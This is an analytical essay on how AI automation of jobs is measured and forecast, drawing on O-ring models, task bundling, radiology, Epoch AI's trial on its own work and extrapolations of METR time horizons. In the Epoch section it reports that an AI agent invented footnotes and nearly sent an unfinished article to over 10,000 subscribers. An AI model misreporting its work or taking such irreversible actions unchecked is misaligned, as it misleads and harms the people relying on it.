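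Measuring what people still do would help show where the limit is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour. If AI took over coding and review became the constraint, researchers should spend more of their time on review. Capital's share of spending is harder to interpret because it also rises when a company buys more chips for reasons unrelated to replacing staff.

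### Twenty tasks, each with a 90% chance

A percentage can also mislead when it is an average of probabilities. Suppose a job has 20 tasks and AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each, independently of the others. On average AI can do 18 of them, but the chance that it can do all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. For the 28 tasks in O*NET's entry for bookkeepers, the chance would be 5%. A 50% chance of being able to do all 28 would require a probability of about 97.6% for each task.

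As with the steps of a workflow, this result depends on the tasks being independent. If all 20 tasks had the same obstacle, such as software that no agent can open, the chance that AI could do the whole job could be as high as 90%.

The result also depends on how many tasks the job is divided into. If each task were split in two and each half still had a 90% chance of being automated, the formula would put the chance of automating all 40 at 1.5%, although the job hasn't changed. The formula wrongly treats the two halves as independent, when an AI that can do one half of a task can probably do the other. The 12% figure is a useful warning about averages, but it isn't an estimate for a real job.

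### O-rings and weak links

Economists have studied what happens to the human work that remains after part of a job is automated, when the parts depend on one another. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so one task done badly can ruin the value of others done well.

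If a job's output depends on the product of its tasks' quality, each task is more valuable when people or machines do the others well. Take a job with five tasks, each done at a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The product is 0.59. If AI raises four of them to 0.99, the product rises to 0.86, and the fifth task is now the weakest. A small improvement in that task now raises the product nearly 1.5 times as much as it would have before. The firm then has good reason to keep a careful person on the task, and perhaps to pay her more.

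Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb extend this to automation in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks, so when a machine takes one over, she can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the fraction of her time that she spends on it. Working alone, she gives half her time to each, and the product of the two qualities is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Suppose a machine can do either task at a quality of 0.4, which is below her 0.5. Giving it one task still raises the product to 0.4, because she can spend all her time on the other and do it perfectly. Giving it both would lower the product to 0.16.

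Scoring each task separately would lead to the wrong decision in both cases. It would rule out the machine for the first task because the machine is worse than the worker. If the machine then improved to 0.6, it would beat her original quality of 0.5 on each task, so separate scores would favour using it for both. But it would still do worse alone (0.36) than with her (0.6). Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another in this way.

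Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply a related idea to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". How much these matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI makes a share s of the original cost of production free, the most that output can grow for the same spending is:

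(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0, the tasks must stay in fixed proportions and the formula gives Amdahl's limit, which is fivefold for a share of 80%. If σ is 0.5, the limit for the same share is 25-fold. As σ approaches 1, the limit grows without bound. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 1, so the work that people still do restrains growth even after machines have taken over most tasks.

The bookkeeper's firm might substitute free AI work for some of the human work that is left. For example, AI could reconcile every account daily instead of monthly, which would catch many errors early and leave her less to watch for. The fivefold limit would then be too low. Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for most individual jobs, and any forecast built on the limit would change depending on whether it is fivefold or 25-fold.

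### Firms can drop or redesign the remaining tasks

All these arguments assume that the tasks AI can't do must stay in the job, but a firm may be able to drop them or give them to someone else. In the example with 20 tasks, AI could do every task in only 12% of jobs, but it would leave no more than two tasks in about 68%. If firms could always drop or reassign up to two tasks, they could eliminate that 68% of jobs.

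The kitchen-equipment firm could ask suppliers to check payment dates on a website, so that few of them call. It could give the remaining queries to the office manager and have an outside accountant check for fraud once a month. The bookkeeper's job would be gone, even though AI would be no better than before at answering difficult suppliers or noticing odd payments.

Redesign has drawbacks that the task list doesn't show. The office manager has to find several hours a week, and the accountant, who sees the books only once a month, may miss a fraud that the bookkeeper would have noticed the same day. Epoch AI's review points out that when firms automate some tasks, complementary tasks often become more important and workers spend more time on them. A firm that treats these tasks as leftovers may discard the part of the job that has just become most valuable.

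Radiology is the usual example of a job that has lasted because AI does only some of its tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls that in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, some of which find possible tumours or help draft reports. Yet radiologists are in short supply, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month.

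Besides reading a scan, a radiologist compares it with the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, tells others the result and signs the report. *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, describes most jobs as bundles of tasks "that must be performed together" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review). This fits the weak-link account, but an ageing population has also increased the demand for scans, so the shortage of radiologists doesn't show that AI has made them more valuable. It also doesn't show that these tasks will always be bundled. A hospital that could let software sign off normal scans and have other doctors explain the results might need fewer radiologists, even if AI got no better at reading scans.

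## Where a job begins and ends

To test whether AI can do the bookkeeper's job, somebody first has to describe the job, which is harder than describing one of her tasks. Other people with her title do different work, and no list includes everything she does. The firm may also change her job once it starts using AI, making the description outdated.

### One title for many different posts

Arntz and colleagues objected to Frey and Osborne that people with the same job title do different things. Some clerks in the bookkeeper's official occupation code invoices all day at large companies. An AI system might be able to replace one of those clerks without coming close to replacing the bookkeeper, so "AI can do bookkeeping" could be true of the clerk's job but not of hers.

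If she moved to a company with separate payroll and debt-collection staff, she might keep her title but lose half her work. A successful trial of AI at one firm is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform at another, unless someone compares the duties as well as the titles.

Translating job descriptions into standard activities makes jobs easier to compare, but it removes detail. LKYCIC, a research centre in Singapore, does this with a set of activities from O*NET. It gives the example of a financial analyst and a digital marketing manager, who may both analyse business or financial data. The shared label doesn't show whether an AI system that can do one analysis can do the other.

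Autor and Thompson (2025) also point out in *Expertise* that the same task may be expert work in one occupation and inexpert work in another, so automating it can replace experts in the first and make the remaining work more expert in the second. If coding invoices is the hardest thing a junior clerk does, AI that takes it over leaves the clerk with easier work. The bookkeeper would be left with a harder job, because coding invoices is among the easiest things she does.

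People's work also crosses the official boundaries between occupations. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, cites an OpenAI finding about work-related ChatGPT messages that match activities particular to some occupation. In 43.5% of these messages, the activity traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's own. OpenAI takes this as a sign that AI lets people attempt a wider range of work. But there is no comparison from before ChatGPT, so the finding could also mean that the official lists never described people's jobs very well.

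### Work that nobody writes down

During the month-end close, the bookkeeper knows that the sales manager ignores emails but will settle a disputed bill if she catches him before lunch. She also notices that the haulier has billed twice for one delivery, although nobody asked her to check. O*NET's entry for her occupation lists 28 tasks, and neither of these things is among them.

Noticing problems is especially hard to test. An evaluator who asks an AI system whether the haulier has billed twice has already done the hard part, which is suspecting it. A fairer test would give the system a month of ordinary records with no hint, then count the problems it finds and the false alarms it raises. Even then, the evaluator can only score problems that somebody already knows about.

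Some of her work is making decisions that no instruction covers. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, who co-wrote *Messy Jobs*, gives the example of a building contract that sets a delivery date but doesn't say what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone needs the authority to decide. At the kitchen-equipment firm, the equivalent might be a week when there is enough cash to pay only one of two overdue suppliers. An AI system could recommend which to pay, but the supplier who has to wait will want to speak to someone who can make a promise.

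Garicano argues that the person who decides must also bear the consequences, since people accept a decision more readily from someone they can sue, fire or blame. He considers this a matter of institutions, not of intelligence, and accepts that AI could in principle acquire such standing. Medicine already has a limited version of this accountability. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress, reports that the maker of IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, promises to reimburse clinics for damage from the system's errors if they have followed the instructions. Whether AI can take over a job may therefore depend partly on a contract, which a test of the AI system alone would not cover.

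### How firms redraw jobs

Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns against treating a job as a checklist from which AI crosses off tasks, because the rest of the job may change too. The long-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model of AI chains shows how this could happen. In the short run, a firm takes its jobs and wages as fixed and decides only where to use AI. In the long run, it also decides which tasks belong to which job.

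The model has two opposing costs. A broad job needs a worker with many skills, and the firm pays for all of them even while she uses only one. Narrow jobs avoid this waste, but each time work passes from one person to another, somebody has to explain what has been done and what state it is in. For each job, the cost is:

cost = (total skill its tasks require) × (total time they take + hand-off time)

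The formula measures skill by the wage it commands. Hand-off time is the time a worker spends passing the work on, and it is zero for the last job in the sequence. Demirer and colleagues use the formula to explain why professors wipe their own blackboards. A cleaner would do it for less per minute, but stopping the lecture to find one would cost more than the lower wage would save.

The February version of the paper has a numerical example with two steps, which can stand for two parts of the bookkeeper's work. Coding a batch of invoices takes little skill (2) but a lot of time (4). Deciding how to tax the unusual ones takes more skill (4) and less time (2). Passing the work between two people takes 5. With AI, each step needs a skill of 2 and a time of 2. The last row of the table adds a case that isn't in the paper, in which AI also shortens the hand-off from 5 to 3.

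| | Two separate jobs | One combined job |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26 | (2 + 4) × (4 + 2) = 36 |
| AI helps with both steps | 2 × (2 + 5) + 2 × 2 = 18 | (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16 |
| AI also shortens the hand-off | 2 × (2 + 3) + 2 × 2 = 14 | (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16 |

Without AI, the firm should employ an invoice clerk and a tax specialist. With AI helping on both steps, it should employ one person to do all the work. The two old jobs no longer exist, although AI has not taken over either of them, since a person still has to work on both steps. An evaluator's test of the invoice clerk's job would no longer match any job at the firm.

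If AI also makes hand-offs easier, for example by writing a summary for the next worker, splitting the work between two jobs becomes cheaper again. The February version of the paper suggested that AI may make workers less specialised. The October 2026 version makes no prediction, because AI reduces the cost of both broad jobs and hand-offs. Whether a firm's workers become less specialised depends on how much AI reduces each cost, which no one has measured.

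For simplicity, the model also assumes that the skills for different tasks never overlap. But a person who can settle the tax on an unusual invoice already knows most of what they need to code an ordinary one, so a combined job would cost less than the table implies.

Gans (2026) reaches a similar view in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* by modelling the cost of losing context when work changes hands. In this model, automation splits a job if the machine has standard interfaces that let anyone pass work to it and take work back. It tends to widen the job if running the machine requires knowledge the jobholder already has. AI can also cause firms to regroup tasks without automating any of them, by preserving more context at each hand-off.

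### Weak and strong bundles

Whether AI removes a task from a job or only helps with it depends on how easily the task can be separated from the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either assist with one task while a person remains responsible for both, or do that task alone and leave the other to a person. In a weak bundle the tasks are easy to separate, so AI takes one and the job gets narrower, whereas in a strong bundle they are hard to separate, so AI improves the work but the person keeps the whole job.

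In the model, narrowing a job reduces the number of workers only if demand for the product doesn't respond much to a lower price. If cheaper bookkeeping led small firms to buy far more of it, more people could end up doing the narrower job than did the old one.

Silicon Continent describes three things that hold a bundle of tasks together, and the bookkeeper's job has some of each. The first is unpredictable demand. A supplier who rings about a payment date may turn out to be disputing a delivery, and passing the call back and forth between AI and a person would be slow. The second is that doing one task can make someone better at the next. The bookkeeper spots the haulier's double billing because she codes its invoices every week. The third is that when several people and machines contribute to the accounts, it is hard to tell who caused a mistake, so the firm may prefer one person to answer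 for all of the work.

Garicano uses bookkeeping clerks as an example of a weak bundle, since recording transactions and reconciling ledgers are easy to separate from other work. He contrasts them with accountants, who interpret tax law for a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that over the decade to 2034, employment will grow by 5% for accountants and auditors and fall by 6% for bookkeeping clerks. Frey and Osborne had estimated nearly the same risk of automation for both, at 94% for accountants and auditors and 98% for bookkeeping clerks.

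The contrast fits the theory, but the figures are projections, and they don't show that the strength of the bundle explains the difference. Calling a bundle strong because the job has survived would also be circular. To use the idea in a forecast, researchers would have to measure the cost of separating tasks before seeing what happened to employment. The kitchen-equipment firm's bookkeeper also has a stronger bundle than a clerk who only codes invoices, so a single label for the whole occupation would be wrong for one of them.

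Travel agents show what can happen when a job's bundle of tasks is split up. Customers began booking their own flights and hotels online, and employment of agents is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies, however, rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano argues that this happened because the remaining agents moved to planning expensive trips. Part of the rise could also come from lower-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody who stayed earned more.

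A strong bundle may protect one job but lead to the loss of another. In Gans's model, a firm can keep its most expert role while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task. If the outside accountant's bundle is strong, the accountant could use AI to take over the bookkeeper's records, and the bookkeeper would lose her job even though AI could not do either job on its own.

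### Early signs of regrouping

Job postings offer some evidence that employers are already combining tasks in new ways. Chin and colleagues grouped the work that clients request on Upwork into more than 400 standard tasks. Postings that involve AI ask for slightly more tasks than others and more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets are also about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month.

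This doesn't show that existing jobs have changed. A client who wants an AI system connected to a customer database is buying a service that hardly existed in 2021, so we would expect unusual combinations of tasks. Freelance projects are also easier to redesign than permanent posts, because each one starts with a new description.

Chinese advertisements for ordinary jobs show a similar pattern. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which draws on 750 million of them, finds that technical work increasingly appears alongside coordination, documentation and compliance in the same advertisement. Jobs may be getting broader, but the study cautions that employers may simply be adding more stock wording. Phrases about coordination and reporting are among the most formulaic in job advertisements.

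### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists, which was in effect a forecast about a job based on one of its tasks, reading scans. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet in 2025, according to Works in Progress, US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. According to a press article, *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, the number of radiologists has grown by 17% since 2016.

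One explanation is that radiologists have other duties. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that reading images took only 36% of their time. If AI had done all the image reading and nobody had needed to check it, each radiologist could have handled at most about 1.6 times as many cases.

A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the 36% figure for reading images combines different kinds of radiology job. Much of the remaining time went on teaching and on interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures. Not every radiologist does these, and the study also counted meals. Discussions with colleagues took 17.8% of the time, so reading would make up about two thirds of the work of a radiologist who only read images and discussed them. AI could then triple that radiologist's output. Estimates of how much of "the radiologist's job"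 AI could do can therefore differ by a factor of about two, depending on which radiologist is considered.

However, AI has not taken over all the image reading, so the case does not clearly show whether the other tasks protect the job. In 2025, most approved models detected a single finding in one kind of image, and their accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Some malpractice insurers also refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed.

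Demand for scans also affects how many radiologists hospitals employ. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Hospitals did not lay off radiologists after such changes. Faster results made scans more useful, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American patient rose by 60%. Employment figures alone can't separate the effect of this growth in demand from the effects of the models' limits, the insurers' rules or the radiologists' other duties.

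The way doctors use a tool can also undo its advantage. In a 2004 trial, breast-screening specialists with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a different group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those with prompts seem to have taken the lack of a prompt to mean that the film was clear. A system's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a doctor will do the job with it.

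### Four possible tests for a job

An evaluator could try to test the bookkeeper's job in several ways, and the same AI system might pass one test and fail another.

| Test | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Replace her in the same post | AI gets the same information and the same manager, and the firm wants to keep it |
| Produce the same output by any arrangement | The books are right and suppliers are paid on time without a bookkeeper |
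| Watch employers | Firms stop hiring bookkeepers |
| Let her try AI on her own tasks | She would use the results in her work |

Replacement in the same post is the test closest to what most people mean by "AI can do this job". The test can be too strict, since a system might fail only because it can't answer the telephone, a task the firm could easily give to someone else. It can also be too lenient if the finance manager does part of the work unnoticed. If supervising the bookkeeper took two hours a week and supervising the AI takes ten, the firm has moved eight hours of work a week to a more expensive employee.

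The length of the trial also matters. If someone tries to defraud the firm in one year out of five, a one-year trial has an 80% chance of not testing whether AI would notice.

METR's Thomas Kwa has asked whether an AI system with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the person's job entirely alone. He thinks there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person. The difference would be very large in practice, since a weekly meeting gives a manager about 150 chances over three years to correct mistakes. Any claim that AI can replace a worker should state how much supervision the AI would have.

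A test that accepts any arrangement producing the same output lets the firm redesign the work, so it suits conditions where job boundaries move. But a firm could pass by outsourcing everything to human bookkeepers, so the evaluator has to count everyone's hours. Suppose the work used to take 40 hours from the bookkeeper and two from the finance manager, and now takes five from the office manager, three from an outside accountant and four from the finance manager. The bookkeeper's post has gone completely, but total hours have fallen by 71%, from 42 to 12. That total still omits the time suppliers now spend looking up their own payments. The test also requires a full description of the output, and it is easy to leave out the problems the bookkeeper would have noticed without being asked.

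Hiring data show what employers do, so nobody has to decide what the job contains. But hiring depends on much besides AI. If AI doubled each bookkeeper's output and firms wanted twice as much bookkeeping, employment would stay the same, and hiring data would miss the change. The data could also show a change that AI didn't cause. Chin and colleagues compared 63 categories of freelance work between early 2023 and late 2025. In 43 of them, the results were what one would expect if people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, because the category lost share of postings where ChatGPT use was relatively high or gained share where it was low. But 14 others lost share although ChatGPT use was relatively low, and six gained share although it was high.

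Accounting and bookkeeping's share of Upwork postings also fell between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, by 0.16 percentage points to 3.8%. The number of bookkeeping postings could still have grown if other categories grew faster. Employers also act late, because a firm may keep a good bookkeeper for years after it would have stopped hiring a new one.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

A worker can test AI long before hiring data would show an effect. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done, mostly from the writer's own job, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. The writer ran the trial because AI models had matched industry experts on GDPval soon after its release, with little visible effect on the economy.

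A task counted as completed only if the writer would want to use the result. The writer also forecast when AI would first succeed:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write an article from survey results | Readable, but with so many small errors that rewriting it was easier | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
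| Transfer a finished article to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, but with invented footnotes | 10% | mid-2028 |

The transfer takes the writer about two hours, while building the website would take a person several days. Yet AI did worst on the transfer, which fits METR's finding that time horizons are much shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer on screen. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than 10,000 subscribers. The article wasn't sent, but the writer was watching, ready to step in, and a firm would have to pay somebody to do the same.

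The results depend on how much help the AI received. For the article, the writer supplied the topic and the data, then made about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. For the website, the AI could copy from a finished version that the original developers never had. But someone with more time or better tools might have got more out of the same models, and newer models would probably do better. The writer was also the only judge, knew that the work came from AI, and had particular tastes in prose, so the judgments are a fair test of whether this writer would use AI but a poor way to compare occupations.

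Success on all three tasks would not have meant that AI could do the writer's job. The writer did not choose the tasks to represent the whole job, and expects to move on to other work as AI takes over parts of it. For example, staff have mostly prepared for Epoch's podcast by writing questions in advance. If AI becomes better at that, the hard part will be understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. The writer expects such shifts to continue for several years after AI can do large parts of today's job.

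The kitchen-equipment firm's bookkeeper could run the same kind of trial with a supplier's statement, a monthly report and some disputed bills. Repeating it every six months with the same files would show whether AI was improving, but the files would gradually become less like her work. If she also recorded how she spent her hours each time, she could see whether AI was taking over her job or whether the job was shifting to work the files didn't cover.

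## Forecasting job automation from the length of tasks

Repeating a trial like Epoch AI's would show when AI can do the bookkeeper's job, but only once the AI passes. To estimate the date in advance, many forecasters extrapolate the growth of METR's time horizon until it reaches a length they think is enough for a job. The date depends on how fast the horizon keeps growing and which length they choose.

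### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target length / current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes when Anthropic released it in late November 2025. A 40-hour working week is 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings. On TH1.1, METR's doubling time was 131 days for models released from 2023 onward and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The horizon would therefore reach a week after 381 days at the faster rate and 570 days at the slower one. The same sum gives dates for the other lengths:

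| Target length | Doublings needed | Date at 131 days | Date at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 0.6 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
| Working week (40 hours) | 2.9 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.0 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | December 2028 | June 2030 |

The two rates give dates about a month apart for a working day but 18 months apart for a working year, because each doubling adds 65 days to the difference. An error in the starting horizon matters less. If the people METR timed were 2.3 times faster or slower than typical, an error ErnestScribbler considered, every date in the faster column would move by about five months.

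Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, made a similar calculation to help judge whether companies might start building software they now buy. They fitted lines through the horizons of many leading models instead of starting from a single model, and left out models with horizons above 16 hours, the limit of what METR can measure reliably. They estimate that horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023.

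| Threshold | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working week, 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Working month, 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Working year, 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

For a working month at 50% success, they give an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. They drew 10,000 random samples of the models, refitted the line to each and kept the middle 90% of the dates. The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of tasks. It also depends on the trend since 2023 being the right one to extend. Extending the longer trend gives November 2028, nine months after the interval ends.

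Malo and colleagues call these dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will stop buying software. A working year is more than 60 times as long as the longest tasks in the suite used to produce these figures, and at that length it is no longer obvious what to measure. One person can do a 20-hour task alone. A firm with 2,000 hours of work would usually divide it among several people, who would need extra hours to coordinate but finish months sooner. The project's length could be measured as the hours one person would need, the hours a team would need or the calendar time, and all three could differ.

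### How earlier extrapolations turned out

So far, people who extended METR's trend have mostly underestimated progress. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the time horizons of leading models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with eight later models. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction. At the recent doubling time, a gap of that size is about eight months of progress.

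METR's own first estimate, a doubling time of 212 days, did no better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so that rate would have raised the best horizon to just over three hours by February 2026. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide interval that started at five hours. The faster trend may also have been slightly too slow. It predicts a one-week horizon in December 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reportedly had one when it was released in September. That comparison is weak because it uses results from two different task suites.

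Expected timelines for research have also shortened. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggested that agents might match human researchers on challenging projects lasting months "in under a decade" if recent trends held. Fifteen months later, some of the forecasters discussed below expected AI to take over research within about a year.

The same forecasts look too optimistic when compared with ordinary work. Naam found that time horizons inside OpenAI and Google were far shorter than the benchmark trend implied. A forecaster can therefore predict METR's next results correctly, or even underestimate them, and still expect the automation of office work years too early.

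### Which length stands for a job

The bookkeeper's longest regular task is the month-end close, which takes her about 11 hours. If an 11-hour horizon were enough for her job, the faster trend from Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached it in April 2026. If the job required a horizon of a working year, the same trend would reach it in December 2028.

Neither length is convincing. The shorter one leaves out what she remembers from earlier months, such as the haulier's tendency to bill twice. The longer one counts a year of mostly separate small tasks as a single task, which METR's measure doesn't do. The relevant length is probably how far back she has to remember to do today's work properly, and nobody has measured that for bookkeepers or most other workers.

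The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had to choose a task length for one occupation, software engineers at AI companies. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extended the horizon until it reached a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do such a company's coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The group later replaced this milestone with the "automated coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

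Software engineers could still have jobs after AI meets this definition of an automated coder. The definition depends on whether a company with only AI would be better off than one with only people. A company could prefer AI alone to people alone and still do much better with both, in which case it would keep many of its engineers.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut the 80% horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one. In the same update, he moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months if each doubling takes four to four and a half months. More than a third of the change in his date could therefore have come from his new opinion of what the job requires, rather than from any improvement in AI models.

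By August the group had lost some confidence in the approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

They take the uplift minus one, so that zero means no benefit, and estimate how quickly that number doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the number is 0.5. After three doublings it would be 4, and engineers would work five times as fast. The advantage is that uplift describes people doing their actual jobs. The forecaster still has to make a difficult judgment about how much uplift, instead of what task length, is equivalent to an automated coder.

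### Whether the doublings will get shorter

With a constant doubling time, task horizons grow too slowly to match Kokotajlo's April forecast, which has a median of mid-2028 for the automated coder. Malo and colleagues calculate that even the faster trend doesn't reach a one-year horizon at 80% success until January 2030. Reaching it by mid-2028 requires each doubling to take less time than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential growth.

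A small change is enough. Suppose the first doubling after Claude Opus 4.5 takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

wait = 131 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 days

The horizon reaches a working month in May 2027, four months earlier than with steady growth, and a working year in January 2028, eleven months earlier. The wait never exceeds 1,310 days, however large n becomes, so the horizon would become infinite by June 2029.

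METR's data can't rule this out. The first three doublings would take 131, 118 and 106 days, and METR's interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The same measurements could support a forecast of steady growth or one of an infinite horizon in 2029.

An AI system would have an infinite horizon if its chance of success never fell below 50%, however long the task was. Some forecasters expect something like this because each increase in task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can work alone for an hour may not be able to work alone for two days, but someone who can manage a project for a year can probably manage one for two years. If AI systems learn to plan, keep records and correct their own mistakes, extra length might stop reducing their chance of success.

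The trend could also slow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days.

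The other reason to expect acceleration is that AI may speed up the research that improves it. Several forecasters concluded that this was already happening after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though the public report omits most of the reasoning.

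Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a pace five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

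They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, including the bookkeeper's, will arrive before 2028, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This forecast rests largely on one company's research.

These forecasts changed a great deal in response to an uncertain number. METR's range for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to three times. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, its own contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. The lower figure would not be surprising, since Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas a superhuman researcher would have to choose good research questions too.

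Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. The group's record is a reason for caution about any single update. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. The group explained that it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, new evidence on that question led the group to bring its dates forward again.

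### From a horizon to a share of working hours

A forecaster can estimate how a job's working hours divide among tasks of different lengths, rather than assign the whole job one length. If 60% of the hours go to tasks shorter than a day, an AI system that can do all of those tasks can do 60% of the work. That share rises as AI systems become able to do longer tasks, at a rate that depends on how many of the hours go to very long tasks.

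Tadepalli estimates this for AI research, using the 96 tasks in METR's TH1.1 suite that people had completed under timed conditions, apart from the very short ones. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the total hours. Above that length, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length reduces the hours still to come by the same proportion. For a horizon of h hours, where h is at least four, the share of hours that AI can do is:

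share = 1 − 0.74 × (h/4)^(−k)

The number k determines how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli's main estimate is 1.31, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The plausible range runs from 0.52, where each doubling automates 30% of the remainder, to 1.87, where it automates 73%. The table applies the formula to all three values.

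| Horizon | Share if k = 0.52 | Share if k = 1.31 | Share if k = 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 48% | 70% | 80% |
| Working week | 78% | 96% | 99% |
| Working month | 89% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

With a one-week horizon, people would still do 22% of the work in the first column and about 4% in the second. Amdahl's law then limits the increase in output to about 4.5-fold and 28-fold, respectively. Two forecasters who agree on the horizon and the date could therefore still disagree sixfold about the effect on output.

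The estimate of k depends on very little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks are longer than four hours, and none took people more than 18.5 hours. METR also chose the tasks to test AI, not to represent how researchers spend their time. Among 246 tasks that open-source programmers did on their own projects, those longer than eight hours took up only 10% of the time, compared with 37% in METR's suite. But METR had asked those programmers for tasks that would take no more than two hours, so that set has too few long ones.

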